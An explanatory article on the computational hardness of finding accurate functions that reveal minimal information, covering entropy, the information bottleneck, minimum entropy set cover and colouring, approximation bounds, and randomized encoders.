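# The computational difficulty of finding functions that are accurate and carry as little information as possible

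## What is a minimum-information function, and what makes one hard to find?

A minimum-information function answers a question about its input accurately enough for some purpose while revealing as few bits as possible about that input. For example, a shop that sells alcohol needs to know only whether a customer is at least 18. If customers' dates of birth are spread evenly over a century, stating one takes about 15 bits, but a function that outputs just "yes" or "no" reveals about 0.68 bits.

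The age check is easy to design because every date has exactly one right answer, which leaves only one function to choose. The problem can be hard when several answers are acceptable for the same input, or when a few mistakes are tolerable, because many functions are then accurate enough and they can differ widely in how much they reveal. Finding the least revealing one is NP-hard in most formulations, which means roughly that no fast method works on every instance unless the conjecture P ≠ NP is false. Some formulations are easy, and others allow close approximation. The problem comes up in data compression, in privacy, and in the design of agents that carry only the information they need.

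### Entropy, mutual information and encoders

Let T be a random variable, such as the output of a function with a random input, that takes the value t with probability p(t). Its entropy is

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\,\log_2 p(t),$$

with the convention that 0 log 0 = 0. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to state the value of T (exactly so in the limit, when one encodes long runs of values together). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten about 0.47 bits, and a constant 0.

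The conditional entropy H(T|X) is the average number of bits still needed to state T for someone who already has X. Mutual information is the difference:

$$I(X;T) = H(T) - H(T|X).$$

The mutual information I(X;T) is the average number of bits that T provides about X. It equals H(X) − H(X|T) and, because it is symmetric, also H(T) − H(T|X). It is zero exactly when X and T are independent, and it never exceeds the smaller of H(X) and H(T).

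An encoder is the rule that turns the input X into a representation T. It has no access to the target Y, the variable that T should help to predict. In general, an encoder is a table of probabilities p(t|x) with one row for each input, so the same x may lead to different values of T. In a deterministic encoder, each row puts all its probability on one value. Such an encoder is equivalent to a partition of the possible inputs into groups, and renaming the groups does not change any of the quantities above.

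For a deterministic encoder, I(X;T) and H(T) are equal, because X determines T and so I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X) = H(T) − 0. They differ when the encoder is random. If T is a fair coin flip independent of X, then H(T) is 1 bit and I(X;T) is 0. For this general case, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek chose I(X;T) as the quantity to minimize in *The Information Bottleneck Method*, and remarked that the entropy of T "is normally not what we want to minimize". The choice depends on the purpose. I(X;T) is the relevant measure for limiting leaks about X, but something closer to H(T) is relevant when each value of T must be stored separately.

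### Three ways to demand accuracy

A constant function carries no information about its input, so minimizing information is trivial unless the function must also be accurate. Under the strictest accuracy requirement, each input x has a set of acceptable answers, and the function must return one of them for every input, however rare.

A looser requirement allows mistakes as long as the average loss stays below a limit D. The loss function d(x,t) measures how bad the answer t is when the input is x. Rate-distortion theory, which began with Claude Shannon, studies the smallest I(X;T) compatible with each D. Tishby and colleagues objected that somebody has to supply the loss function, and that an arbitrary choice of loss is an arbitrary choice of which features matter. They pointed out that nobody can write down the correct loss function for speech, since it depends on the auditory system and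 on the sounds people heard early in life.

Their alternative drops the loss function and instead requires I(Y;T), the number of bits that the representation carries about the target, to be at least some minimum value. The joint distribution of X and Y then determines what is relevant. If X is a speech recording and Y is its transcript, the words matter, and the speaker's accent matters only as far as it helps to identify them. Since T depends on Y only through X, I(Y;T) cannot exceed I(X;Y). Minimising I(X;T) subject to this constraint is called the information bottleneck problem.

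### An example with four inputs

Suppose X takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 with equal probability, and Y is a yes-or-no variable with P(Y=1|x) equal to 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1 respectively. Stating X in full takes 2 bits. Y has an entropy of 1 bit, and about 0.234 bits remain when X is known, so an encoder can keep at most about 0.766 bits of information about Y. The table compares eight of the possible ways to group the values of X. The last column gives the error rate of the best guess of Y within each group.

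| Grouping | Bits revealed about X | Bits kept about Y | Wrong guesses of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3,4} | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| {1}, {2,3,4} | 0.811 | 0.311 | 25% |
| {1,2}, {3,4} | 1 | 0.714 | 5% |
| {1,3}, {2,4} | 1 | 0.007 | 45% |
| {1,4}, {2,3} | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| {1}, {2,3}, {4} | 1.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| {1,2}, {3}, {4} | 1.5 | 0.740 | 5% |
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 2 | 0.766 | 5% |

The amount of information a function carries about X is a poor guide to how much it carries about Y. The grouping {1,2}, {3,4} carries half of the information in X and keeps 93% of what X carries about Y. The grouping {1,3}, {2,4} carries the same amount about X but keeps almost nothing about Y, because each of its groups mixes an input where Y is unlikely with one where Y is likely.

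The three demands also differ in what they require for this small table. Guesses based on the grouping {1,2}, {3,4} are wrong 5% of the time, the same rate as with full knowledge of the input. A floor of 0.72 bits on I(Y;T) rules out this grouping and raises the lowest-information deterministic encoder to 1.5 bits. For the strict demand, suppose that an answer is a forecast of P(Y=1) and is acceptable if it lies within 0.05 of the true value. The forecast 0.05 is then acceptable for inputs 1 and 2, and 0.95 for inputs 3 and 4, but no forecast is acceptable for both 2 and 3, so the minimum is 1 bit.

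Randomness can further reduce how much an encoder reveals about X. To keep at least 0.5 bits about Y, a deterministic encoder must reveal at least 1 bit about X, because those that reveal less keep at most 0.311 bits about Y. A randomized encoder could instead report whether X is in {1,2} or {3,4} with probability 0.701 and output a blank otherwise. It keeps 0.701 × 0.714, or just over 0.5 bits about Y, and reveals only 0.701 bits about X. Its entropy H(T) is about 1.58 bits, more than the deterministic encoder's 1 bit, because the blanks occur at random.

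Four inputs have 15 partitions, few enough to list by hand. Ten inputs have 115,975, and twenty have about 5.2 × 10¹³. At a million partitions per second, a computer would need about twenty months to test them all.

A problem with this many candidates is not necessarily hard. Twenty towns can be joined into a road network without loops in 20¹⁸ ways, more than 10²³, yet a computer can find the cheapest such network (the minimum spanning tree) in a fraction of a second. It is always safe to add the cheapest remaining road that closes no loop, so an algorithm can build the answer road by road without looking at most of the candidates. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, described a new and still faster deterministic algorithm by Khanna, Putterman and Song, whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. A proof of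 hardness has to exclude every such shortcut, including those nobody has thought of yet.

### What "hard" means

Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input. For the problems here, the usual input is an explicit table that lists every probability as a fraction, so the size of the problem is essentially the number of entries. Because the table is exact, any hardness comes from the search itself, not from a shortage of data. But a table for 30 yes-or-no features has more than a billion rows, so an algorithm that is fast relative to the size of the table may still be impractical when there are many features.

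P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input length. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed list means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a method of finding such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. P equals NP if solutions that can be checked quickly can always be found quickly. Optimisation problems fit this framework once they have a threshold, as in "is there an accurate enough function that reveals at most h bits?"

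Nobody can yet prove that such questions lack fast algorithms, so theorists compare problems by reduction. A reduction from problem A to problem B is an efficient translation of each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Any fast algorithm for B then yields one for A. B is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. To show that a new problem is NP-hard, it is enough to reduce one known NP-hard problem to it. Reducing the new problem to a hard one does not show that the new problem is hard, because easy problems also reduce to hard ones.

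*On the Hardness of Entropy Minimization and Related Problems* (Kovačević, Stanojević and Šenk, 2012) gives a reduction from Partition, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers splits into two parts with equal sums. Take the list 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and divide each number by the total, 10, to get the probabilities of six values of an input X. Then ask whether some encoder with a two-valued output T carries a full bit of information about X. Because I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X) and T has at most 1 bit of entropy, an encoder does this only if both outputs are equally likely and T is a deterministic function of X. Such an encoder splits the numbers into two parts with equal sums, here 3 + 2 and 2 + 1 + 1 + 1. A fast algorithm for the question about encoders would therefore solve Partition.

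The goal here is to get as much information as possible through a narrow output, which is the reverse of a minimum-information problem. The same mechanism can make minimization hard, because an entropy often reaches its extreme value only if certain probabilities add up exactly, and deciding whether they can is hard. Kovačević and colleagues proved that minimum-entropy coupling, the search for the least random way to link two given distributions, is hard by reduction from a close relative of Partition.

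Partition is hard only when its numbers are very large. An algorithm can go through the list and record every sum it can reach so far, which takes about as many steps as the length of the list times the total. This is quick for small numbers but infeasible for numbers of a hundred digits, even if the list fits on a page. A problem is strongly NP-hard if it stays NP-hard even when all its numbers are bounded by a power of the input length. The standard example is 3-Partition, which asks whether 3m numbers, each between a quarter and a half of a target sum, can be divided into m triples that each add up to the target. Kovačević and colleagues applied the same translation to 3-Partition, with m outputs and log₂ m bits in place of two outputs and one bit, and concluded that finding the most informative encoder with m outputs is strongly NP-hard. The problem therefore stays hard even when the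 probability table contains only coarse frequencies that one could count in a dataset of moderate size, whereas ordinary NP-hardness might depend on extremely precise probabilities.

Many results about entropy are stated as NP-hardness rather than NP-completeness because checking a certificate can mean comparing a sum of terms like p log p with a threshold, and those terms are usually irrational. Kovačević and colleagues compared this with deciding whether a sum of square roots is at most a given whole number, a problem nobody has proved to be in NP. They proved NP-completeness for special thresholds, where the check needs only exact addition, and left the general case open.

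NP-hardness concerns finding the exact optimum, but a near-optimal function may be enough for a user. An algorithm has an additive error of 0.1 bits if its result is always within 0.1 bits of the best possible. Error in information is better measured as a difference than as a ratio, because the optimum may be at or near zero. A polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) is a family of algorithms that achieves any fixed positive error ε in polynomial time. The exponent may depend on ε. For example, a running time of n raised to the power 1/ε is polynomial for each fixed ε, but it is 10³⁰ steps when n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1.

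APX-hard problems have no approximation scheme unless P = NP. One example is vertex cover, the task of choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link has a chosen endpoint. Even when no point has more than three links, a polynomial-time algorithm that always came within a factor clearly below 145/144 of the optimum would prove P = NP, according to Computational Complexity's *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (2026). So some NP-hard problems have an approximation scheme and others don't, and for anyone who wants to use the function, this difference may matter more than NP-hardness itself.

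### Why the shape of the function matters

A function is convex, like a bowl, if its value at the midpoint between two points is never more than the average of its values at those points. It is concave, like a dome, if its value there is never less. If a function is convex and the permitted region has no holes or gaps, a method that keeps moving downhill reaches the lowest point. If the function is concave, the low points are at the edges of the region, and moving downhill leads to whichever edge is on the starting side, even if another edge is lower.

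Entropy is a concave function, which means its graph is shaped like a dome. Suppose T is a yes-or-no variable and the accuracy requirement allows P(T=yes) to be anything from 0.2 to 0.9. The entropy is 0.72 bits at 0.2, rises to 1 bit at 0.5 and falls to 0.47 bits at 0.9. A downhill search that starts at 0.4 stops at 0.2 and misses the lower value at 0.9. One such choice has only two ends to compare, but n independent choices give a region with 2ⁿ corners. Kovačević and colleagues make the general point that a concave function on a bounded region with flat sides takes its minimum at a corner, and a method may have to visit all the corners, or a large share of them, to find out which. Maximising entropy is a standard task with standard methods, because it is equivalent to finding the bottom of a bowl.

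H(T) and I(X;T) have different shapes as functions of the encoder, which affects how hard they are to minimise. H(T) is concave. For example, an encoder that always outputs "a" and one that always outputs "b" both have zero entropy, but their average outputs each letter with probability 1/2 and has an entropy of 1 bit. That average still reveals nothing about X, and in general I(X;T) is a convex function of the encoder when the distribution of X is fixed. The encoders that satisfy a limit on average loss also form a convex set, so minimising I(X;T) under such a limit is a convex problem, and Tishby and colleagues describe a classical iterative method that converges to its minimum.

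This no longer holds when I(Y;T) must stay above a floor. In the four-input example, suppose one encoder sends {1,2} to "a" and {3,4} to "b", and another swaps the labels. Both keep 0.714 bits about Y. Their average outputs "a" or "b" with equal probability for every input, so it keeps no information about Y. The set of encoders that satisfy the floor therefore has gaps, and a downhill search can get stuck at the edge of one.

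A problem's shape can suggest that it is hard but cannot prove it. Suppose the distribution of X is fixed, T may take at most m values, and the aim is to minimise the joint entropy H(X,T), the number of bits needed to state both. This is a concave problem with a vast number of corners, but Kovačević and colleagues point out that it is trivial because every deterministic function of X attains the minimum. They also proved, by reduction from 3-Partition, that maximising I(X;T) over the same set of encoders is strongly NP-hard.

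### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

All the hardness results so far assume that P ≠ NP. Some papers make a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT on n variables needs time $2^{cn}$, where 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from three-part clauses can be made true. Researchers have used the hypothesis to derive how slow algorithms must be, not only that they can't run in polynomial time. For example, if it holds, finding k mutual friends among n people takes time about n to a power proportional to k, so trying every group is close to the best possible method.

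The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time, apart from a polynomial factor, is

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

This grows more slowly than $2^{cn}$ for every positive c, though still much faster than any polynomial. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a second refutation, found by an internal Claude model. Fortnow explains the consequences in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support, but they may still be true. The new algorithm does not yield a faster one for Subset Sum, the relative of Partition from which Kovačević and colleagues derived the hardness of coupling. Translating Subset Sum into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the saving disappears.

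The refutation does not affect NP-hardness theorems, which show that a polynomial algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give polynomial algorithms for all of NP. No one has found a polynomial algorithm for 3-SAT. The refutation also does not speed up any actual computation. Using OpenAI's own parameters, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

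Confidence in precise guesses about exponential running times has weakened. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch suggested a more modest replacement: for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^c}$. Belief in P ≠ NP has barely moved. Aaronson lowered his confidence from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture.

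## How hard is it when every answer must be acceptable?

Under the strictest demand, each input comes with a list of acceptable answers and the encoder must always give one of them. Let there be n equally likely inputs, and let S_j be the set of inputs for which answer j is acceptable. A deterministic encoder assigns every input to some answer whose set contains it. If n_j inputs receive answer j, the encoder reveals

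$$H(T)=\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\log_2\frac{n}{n_j}$$

bits about its input. Halperin and Karp introduced the task of minimising this quantity in *The minimum entropy set cover problem* (2005).

The same problem describes a policy. The inputs are states, the answers are actions, and S_j contains the states in which action j is acceptable. A deterministic policy picks one acceptable action in each state, and H(T) is the number of bits that an observer of the action learns about the state. (Random choice among acceptable actions changes the problem, and the next section deals with it.)

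Halperin and Karp came to the problem from genetics. A DNA reading with gaps, such as 01?1, is compatible with several complete sequences, and the geneticist wants to assign each reading to a compatible sequence so that the data as a whole are as probable as possible. The natural estimate of a sequence's probability is the share of readings assigned to it, n_j/n. The probability of all the data is then the product of these shares over the readings, which equals 2 to the power −nH(T), so the most likely assignment is the one with the least entropy.

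An encoder can use more answers than another and still have lower entropy. One that gives the same answer to 990 of 1,000 inputs and a different answer to each of the other ten uses eleven answers but reveals only 0.11 bits. An encoder that splits the inputs evenly between two answers reveals one bit.

Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard. Suppose every answer is acceptable for exactly three inputs. Then at most three inputs can share an answer, so the entropy is at least log₂(n/3), with equality only if the inputs split into triples that each share an answer. Deciding whether such a split exists is exact cover by 3-sets, which is NP-complete.

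### The greedy algorithm

The greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the answer that is acceptable for the most remaining inputs and assigns it to all of those inputs, until none remain. In an example with six inputs and three answers, a is acceptable for inputs 2, 3, 4 and 5, b for 1, 2 and 3, and c for 4, 5 and 6.

1. Answer a fits four inputs, and b and c fit three each. Inputs 2, 3, 4 and 5 receive a.
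2. Inputs 1 and 6 remain, and no answer fits both. Input 1 receives b.
3. Input 6 receives c.

The greedy algorithm's groups have sizes 4, 1 and 1, so its output reveals 1.25 bits. The best encoder never uses a, gives b to the first three inputs and c to the last three, and reveals 1 bit. The greedy algorithm did worse because its large first group left two inputs that each needed a separate group.

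In ordinary set cover, where the aim is to use as few answers as possible, the greedy algorithm may use about ln n times as many answers as necessary, where n is the number of inputs. This is essentially the best ratio a fast algorithm can guarantee. When the aim is to minimize entropy instead, the greedy algorithm exceeds the minimum by at most a constant, however many inputs there are. According to Bonchiş and Istrate's *Improved approximation algorithms for low-density instances of the Minimum Entropy Set Cover Problem* (2012), Halperin and Karp's original constant was 3 bits. The exact constant is log₂ e, about 1.4427 bits.

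### Why the loss is at most log e

Cardinal, Fiorini and Joret (2010), in *Minimum Entropy Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, prove this by dual fitting, a technique that turns an algorithm's own output into a lower bound on the optimum. Give each input v a price y_v, possibly negative, such that every group S of inputs that could share an answer satisfies

$$\sum_{v\in S} y_v \;\le\; \frac{|S|}{n}\log_2\frac{n}{|S|}.$$

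The right-hand side is what the group would contribute to the entropy. The optimal encoder splits the inputs into groups of this kind, so adding up the inequality over its groups shows that the sum of all prices is at most the optimal entropy, OPT. (In the language of linear programming, the prices are a feasible solution of the dual problem.)

Now let g_v be the size of the group in which the greedy algorithm put v, and set

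$$y_v=\frac1n\log_2\frac{n}{e\,g_v}.$$

The greedy encoder's entropy is the average of log₂(n/g_v), so the assigned values add up to that entropy minus log₂ e. If they satisfy the inequality, the greedy encoder's entropy is at most OPT + log₂ e.

To check the inequality, take any group S of s inputs that could share an answer and list them in the order in which the algorithm assigned them. At the start of the round that assigned the first, all s were free and one answer fitted them all. The algorithm chose an answer that fitted at least as many, so the first input has g_v ≥ s. At the start of the second input's round at least s − 1 members of S were free, so it has g_v ≥ s − 1, and so on down to 1. The product of the g_v over S is therefore at least s!, which is at least (s/e)^s. Hence

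$$\sum_{v\in S}y_v\;\le\;\frac1n\left(s\log_2\frac ne-s\log_2\frac se\right)=\frac sn\log_2\frac ns,$$

as required. The number e enters only through this estimate of the factorial.

For the six inputs above, the lower bound is −0.19 bits, which is useless because entropy is never negative. The guarantee becomes informative when the entropies are larger. If the greedy algorithm returns 12 bits, no encoder can get below 10.55 bits.

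Cardinal and colleagues also report that, for every constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to come within log₂ e − ε bits of the optimum. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on the greedy algorithm's worst-case guarantee by any constant amount. They adapt a proof by Feige, Lovász and Tetali for a related covering problem.

Halperin and Karp nevertheless gave a polynomial-time approximation scheme for the same problem. The two results are compatible if the scheme's error is a percentage of the optimum, as is usual for such schemes. When the optimum is 0.5 bits, a 10% error is only 0.05 bits, whereas the greedy guarantee allows a solution with almost four times the optimum. When the optimum is 100 bits, a 10% error is 10 bits, and the greedy guarantee is much better.

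### Two acceptable answers for each input

The problem is somewhat easier when each input has exactly two acceptable answers. It can then be drawn as a graph, with a point for each answer and a line for each input joining its two acceptable answers. Choosing an answer means pointing the line towards one of its ends, so the problem is called minimum entropy orientation. In *Minimum Entropy Orientations*, Cardinal, Fiorini and Joret (2008) proved that finding the exact optimum is still NP-hard, even if the graph can be drawn without crossing lines. They also showed that a simple rule comes within 1 bit of the optimum. The rule gives each input whichever of its two answers is acceptable for more inputs overall.

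The proof is short. Let d_j be the number of inputs for which answer j is acceptable, and let D_v be the larger of the two values of d_j for input v. In the optimal encoder, the group that contains v has at most D_v members, so OPT is at least the average of log₂(n/D_v). If the rule gives answer j to n_j inputs, this average equals

$$\sum_j\frac{n_j}{n}\log_2\frac{n}{d_j}=\sum_j\frac{n_j}{n}\log_2\frac{2n}{d_j}-1.$$

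Each input has two acceptable answers, so the numbers d_j/2n add up to 1. The sum on the right is therefore the average code length of the answers when the code is designed for the probabilities d_j/2n instead of the true ones. This length is at least the entropy of the answers, so the rule's entropy is at most OPT + 1.

A ring with an even number n of inputs attains this bound. Every answer is acceptable for two inputs, so the rule allows any choice. If all the lines point clockwise, each input gets its own answer and the entropy is log₂ n. If neighbouring inputs are paired so that each pair shares an answer, the entropy is log₂ n − 1.

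The rule runs in linear time. It uses only the two answers in question, so one can estimate the least possible entropy from a random sample of answers, without reading the whole instance. If no answer is acceptable for more than Δ inputs, the method of Cardinal and colleagues takes about Δ⁴log²Δ/ε² steps, regardless of n. With high probability, its estimate is at least OPT and at most 1 + ε bits above it.

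The greedy algorithm has no such guarantee here. On one family of instances with two answers per input, its loss approaches the full 1.44 bits.

The proof uses the figure 2 only as the average number of acceptable answers. Bonchiş and Istrate showed that if the average is f, giving each input its most widely acceptable answer produces a function that carries at most log₂ f bits more than the optimum. This guarantee is better than the greedy one when f is below e, about 2.72. They also considered splitting the inputs between the two methods, and found that their bound is always best when one method is used for every input.

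### Inputs that the encoder must tell apart

Sometimes the specification lists only the pairs of inputs that must get different answers, not the acceptable answers themselves. These pairs define a graph with a vertex for each input and an edge between the two inputs in each pair. A valid encoder is a colouring of this graph in which neighbours have different colours. The lowest entropy of any such colouring is the graph's chromatic entropy, which Alon and Orlitsky studied in 1996. *Entropy and Graphs* (2013) points out that it is 0 for a graph without edges and H(X) for a graph in which every pair has an edge.

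Such graphs arise in coding with side information. Alice wants to tell Bob the value of X, and Bob already knows a related variable Y that Alice cannot see. In an example from Cardinal and colleagues, X is a, b or c and Y is 0 or 1. Every combination except (b, 1) and (c, 0) can occur. Alice can use the same codeword for b and c, because Bob can tell from Y which one she means. She must distinguish a from b because Y could be 0, and a from c because Y could be 1. In general, the confusability graph has an edge between two values of X if some value of Y is possible with both. If a, b and c are equally likely, Alice's message carries 0.92 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for stating X in full.

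Bob may need only some function of X and Y. In that case, *On Network Functional Compression* (Feizi and Médard, 2010) draws an edge between two values of X only if they give different results for some value of Y that is possible with both. For example, suppose X is 0, 1, 2 or 3 and Y is 0 or 1, independent and uniform, and Bob wants to know whether X + Y is odd. Alice needs to send only whether X is odd, which takes 1 bit instead of the 2 needed to send X.

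*Fractional Graph Coloring for Functional Compression with Side Information* (Malak, 2022) gives an example in which X has five equally likely values and the graph is a ring. At most two vertices can share a colour, so the best groups have sizes 2, 2 and 1, and the chromatic entropy is 1.52 bits. Alice can use fewer bits by encoding two successive values of X together. Eight colours are enough for the 25 pairs, and she then uses about 1.48 bits per value. As she encodes longer blocks, the number of bits per value approaches a limit called graph entropy, which is log₂ 2.5, or 1.32 bits, for this ring.

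### Why colouring is so much harder

Minimum entropy colouring is a set cover problem in which a set of inputs can share an answer if no edge joins two of them. Such a set is called independent. The greedy proof still holds, but the problem instance is now just the graph, and the number of independent sets can be exponential in the graph's size. Even the first greedy step, finding the largest independent set, is NP-hard.

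Cardinal and colleagues report that, for every ε > 0, it is NP-hard to find the chromatic entropy to within (1 − ε) log₂ n bits. The trivial colouring, which gives each of the n vertices its own colour, has an entropy of at most log₂ n. Since the optimum cannot be negative, the trivial colouring's entropy is never more than log₂ n bits above it. A fast algorithm therefore cannot guarantee a much better result than an encoder that merges nothing.

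The number comes from two extreme kinds of graph. In the first, n^ε colours are enough, so the entropy is at most ε log₂ n. In the second, no independent set has more than n^ε vertices, so every colour has a probability of at most n^ε/n and the entropy is at least (1 − ε) log₂ n. An algorithm with a substantially better guarantee could tell these two kinds of graph apart, which is NP-hard. This is a worst-case result, and many graphs in practice have more structure.

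| Graph | Exact minimum | Error that a fast algorithm can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Complement of an interval graph | polynomial time | 0 |
| Interval graph, equal probabilities | open as of 2010 | 1 bit |
| Interval graph, unequal probabilities | strongly NP-hard | 1.44 bits |
| Chordal graph, equal probabilities | NP-hard | 1.44 bits |
| Perfect graph | NP-hard | 1.44 bits |
| At most Δ neighbours per vertex | NP-hard | log₂(Δ + 2) − 0.14 bits |
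| Any graph | NP-hard | nothing below (1 − ε) log₂ n bits |

The greedy guarantee still holds for perfect graphs, a large family that includes the interval and chordal graphs, because a polynomial-time algorithm can find their largest independent sets. If an algorithm can only find independent sets within a factor β of the largest, the guarantee weakens by log₂ β bits, which gives the row for graphs with at most Δ neighbours per vertex. That row adds little, since any colouring with Δ + 1 colours already has at most log₂(Δ + 1) bits of entropy.

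In an interval graph, the vertices are intervals, such as the times of meetings, and an edge joins any two that overlap. Finding the fewest rooms for the meetings is easy, but finding the room assignment with the least entropy is strongly NP-hard when the meetings have different weights. Cardinal, Fiorini and Van Assche showed in *On Minimum Entropy Graph Colorings* (2004) that a colouring of least entropy may need arbitrarily many more colours than the minimum. They also showed that the problem remains hard on planar graphs even when a colouring with the fewest colours is given.

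### Numerical answers with a tolerance are easy

The first row of the table covers the common case where the answer is a number and each input accepts any value in some interval, as with the forecasts in the previous section that had to lie within 0.05 of the truth. If every two intervals in a group overlap, they all have a point in common, so the whole group can share one answer. The encoder has to separate only pairs of inputs whose intervals do not overlap, and these pairs are the edges of the complement of an interval graph. Gijswijt, Jost and Queyranne proved that a polynomial-time algorithm solves this case exactly, whatever the probabilities.

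An exchange argument shows why. Let t be the answer that the most probable group receives in an optimal encoder. Moving another input that accepts t into this group makes the distribution more uneven and so lowers the entropy. The group must therefore already contain every input that accepts t. The remaining intervals lie entirely to the left or entirely to the right of t, and no answer fits inputs on both sides, so the problem splits into two smaller ones of the same kind. Write C(l, r) for the least contribution to the entropy from intervals strictly between l and r. Then

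$$C(l,r)=\min_{l<t<r}\left[w\log_2\frac1w+C(l,t)+C(t,r)\right],$$

where w is the total probability of those intervals that contain t. Only the right-hand ends of the intervals need testing as values of t, so a computer can fill in the whole table in roughly n³ steps.

### Easy cases in functional compression

Feizi and Médard found another easy case. If every combination of X and Y has a positive probability, Alice can find her best code in polynomial time for any function Bob might want. Two values of X can then share a colour only if they give the same result for every value of Y. If x₁ agrees with x₂ and x₂ with x₃, then x₁ agrees with x₃, so the values of X fall into separate classes, and the best code has one colour for each class. Alice can find the classes by comparing the rows of the function's table.

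This argument fails as soon as some combinations are impossible. If x₂ never occurs together with the one value of Y on which x₁ and x₃ differ, x₂ can share a colour with either x₁ or x₃, but x₁ and x₃ cannot share a colour. We then have to choose which of the two x₂ is grouped with, and many such choices together make the problem hard. Treating every combination as possible always avoids these choices, but it may waste bits. In the example with a, b and c, Alice would have to send all 1.58 bits.

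The other easy cases that Feizi and Médard describe depend on the function. If it is constant on rectangular blocks of the table, and for any two different blocks of X values some possible value of Y separates them, the best code encodes only which block X is in. If the function is strictly increasing in X and every combination of X and Y is possible, all values of X need different colours, so the best code saves nothing over encoding X itself.

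### Policies that keep entropy low over time

Krishna, Latha and colleagues (2026) also use set cover to settle a question about sequential decisions. In *Stochastic Games with Distributional Entropy Objectives*, they study games in which the players steer a whole distribution over states, such as jobs spread over servers. The payoff is the entropy of that distribution, summed over time with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. One player tries to concentrate the distribution and the other tries to disperse it.

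Their hardness proof needs only the first player and no chance events. It creates a starting state for each of m inputs and a final state for each answer, with the distribution initially uniform over the starting states. In each starting state the player picks one acceptable answer and moves to its final state, where the process stays for good. The normalised payoff is

$$(1-\gamma)\log_2 m+\gamma H(T),$$

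where H(T) is the entropy of the chosen answers. The player's best policy is therefore exactly a solution of minimum entropy set cover.

Krishna and colleagues use this to prove that, for every rational γ, approximating the best payoff to within some constant error is NP-hard. They start from a theorem of Petrank about matching triples. In the form they use, each answer fits at most three inputs, and it is NP-hard to distinguish instances in which m/3 answers can cover all m inputs from instances that need at least (1 + c)m/3 answers, for some fixed c > 0. The lowest possible entropy is log₂(m/3) in the first case and at least 0.79c bits higher in the second, apart from a term that vanishes as m grows. The constant c is unspecified and may be very small. But the construction works for any set cover instance, so using the log₂ e theorem instead would raise the limit to about 1.44γ bits.

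Ordinary single-player discounted decision problems, in which each state and action has a fixed reward, can be solved in polynomial time. When the payoff is entropy, the value of an action depends on where the policy sends all the other states. In the games that the proof constructs, a fixed choice of one action per state is optimal for the player who minimises entropy, so randomising or remembering the past does not help, and the difficulty lies entirely in finding that choice.

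## When does allowing random answers make the problem easy?

Finding the least revealing encoder is NP-hard when the encoder must always give the same answer to the same input, as in the previous section. The problem becomes easy if the encoder may choose at random among acceptable answers, provided the aim is to minimise I(X;T) and the possible answers fit in an explicit list.

### Three inputs and a coin

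Suppose there are three equally likely inputs. The only acceptable answer is a for input 1 and b for input 3, and either is acceptable for input 2. A deterministic encoder has to give input 2 the same answer as one of the other inputs, so its answers have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 and reveal 0.918 bits about the input.

Now let the encoder flip a fair coin for input 2. The two answers become equally likely, so H(T) rises to 1 bit. But one time in three the answer is only a coin flip, so H(T|X) is 1/3 and

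$$I(X;T)=1-\tfrac13=0.667\text{ bits}.$$

The coin flip increases H(T), the average number of bits needed to store or send the answer, but it decreases I(X;T), the amount an observer learns about the input from the answer alone. Before seeing the answer, the observer has log₂ 3, or 1.585, bits of uncertainty about the input. If the random encoder outputs a, input 1 has probability 2/3 and input 2 has probability 1/3, which leaves 0.918 bits. The answer b leaves the same amount. A deterministic encoder that groups inputs 1 and 2 leaves 1 bit after a and none after b, or 0.667 bits on average.

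The coin helps only if it is kept hidden. Someone who sees both the coin and the answer is in effect watching a deterministic encoder, and learns 0.918 bits. The encoder also reveals more if it answers the same input twice and flips a new coin each time. The two answers together reveal 0.983 bits, because getting one a and one b shows that the input was 2. The encoder can prevent this by remembering its first answer and repeating it.

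### Why the problem is convex

Written as a formula, Shannon's rate-distortion problem is to find

$$R(D)=\min_{p(t|x)} I(X;T)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{x,t}p(x)\,p(t|x)\,d(x,t)\le D.$$

The strict demand is the special case in which acceptable answers have loss 0, all others have loss 1, and D is 0.

We can show that I(X;T) is convex in the encoder by building a third encoder that flips a hidden coin to choose between two others. An observer who saw the coin as well as T would learn the average of what the two encoders reveal about X, because the coin is independent of X. Hiding the coin cannot increase what the observer learns, so the mixture reveals at most that average. The mixture's loss is exactly the average of the two losses, so it is within the limit if both of them are.

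In the reduction from exact cover by 3-sets, a deterministic encoder can reveal only log₂(n/3) bits if it has triples that cover every input exactly once. A random encoder can reveal equally little using fractional weights on the triples, chosen to add up to 1 at each input, and linear programming finds such weights in polynomial time.

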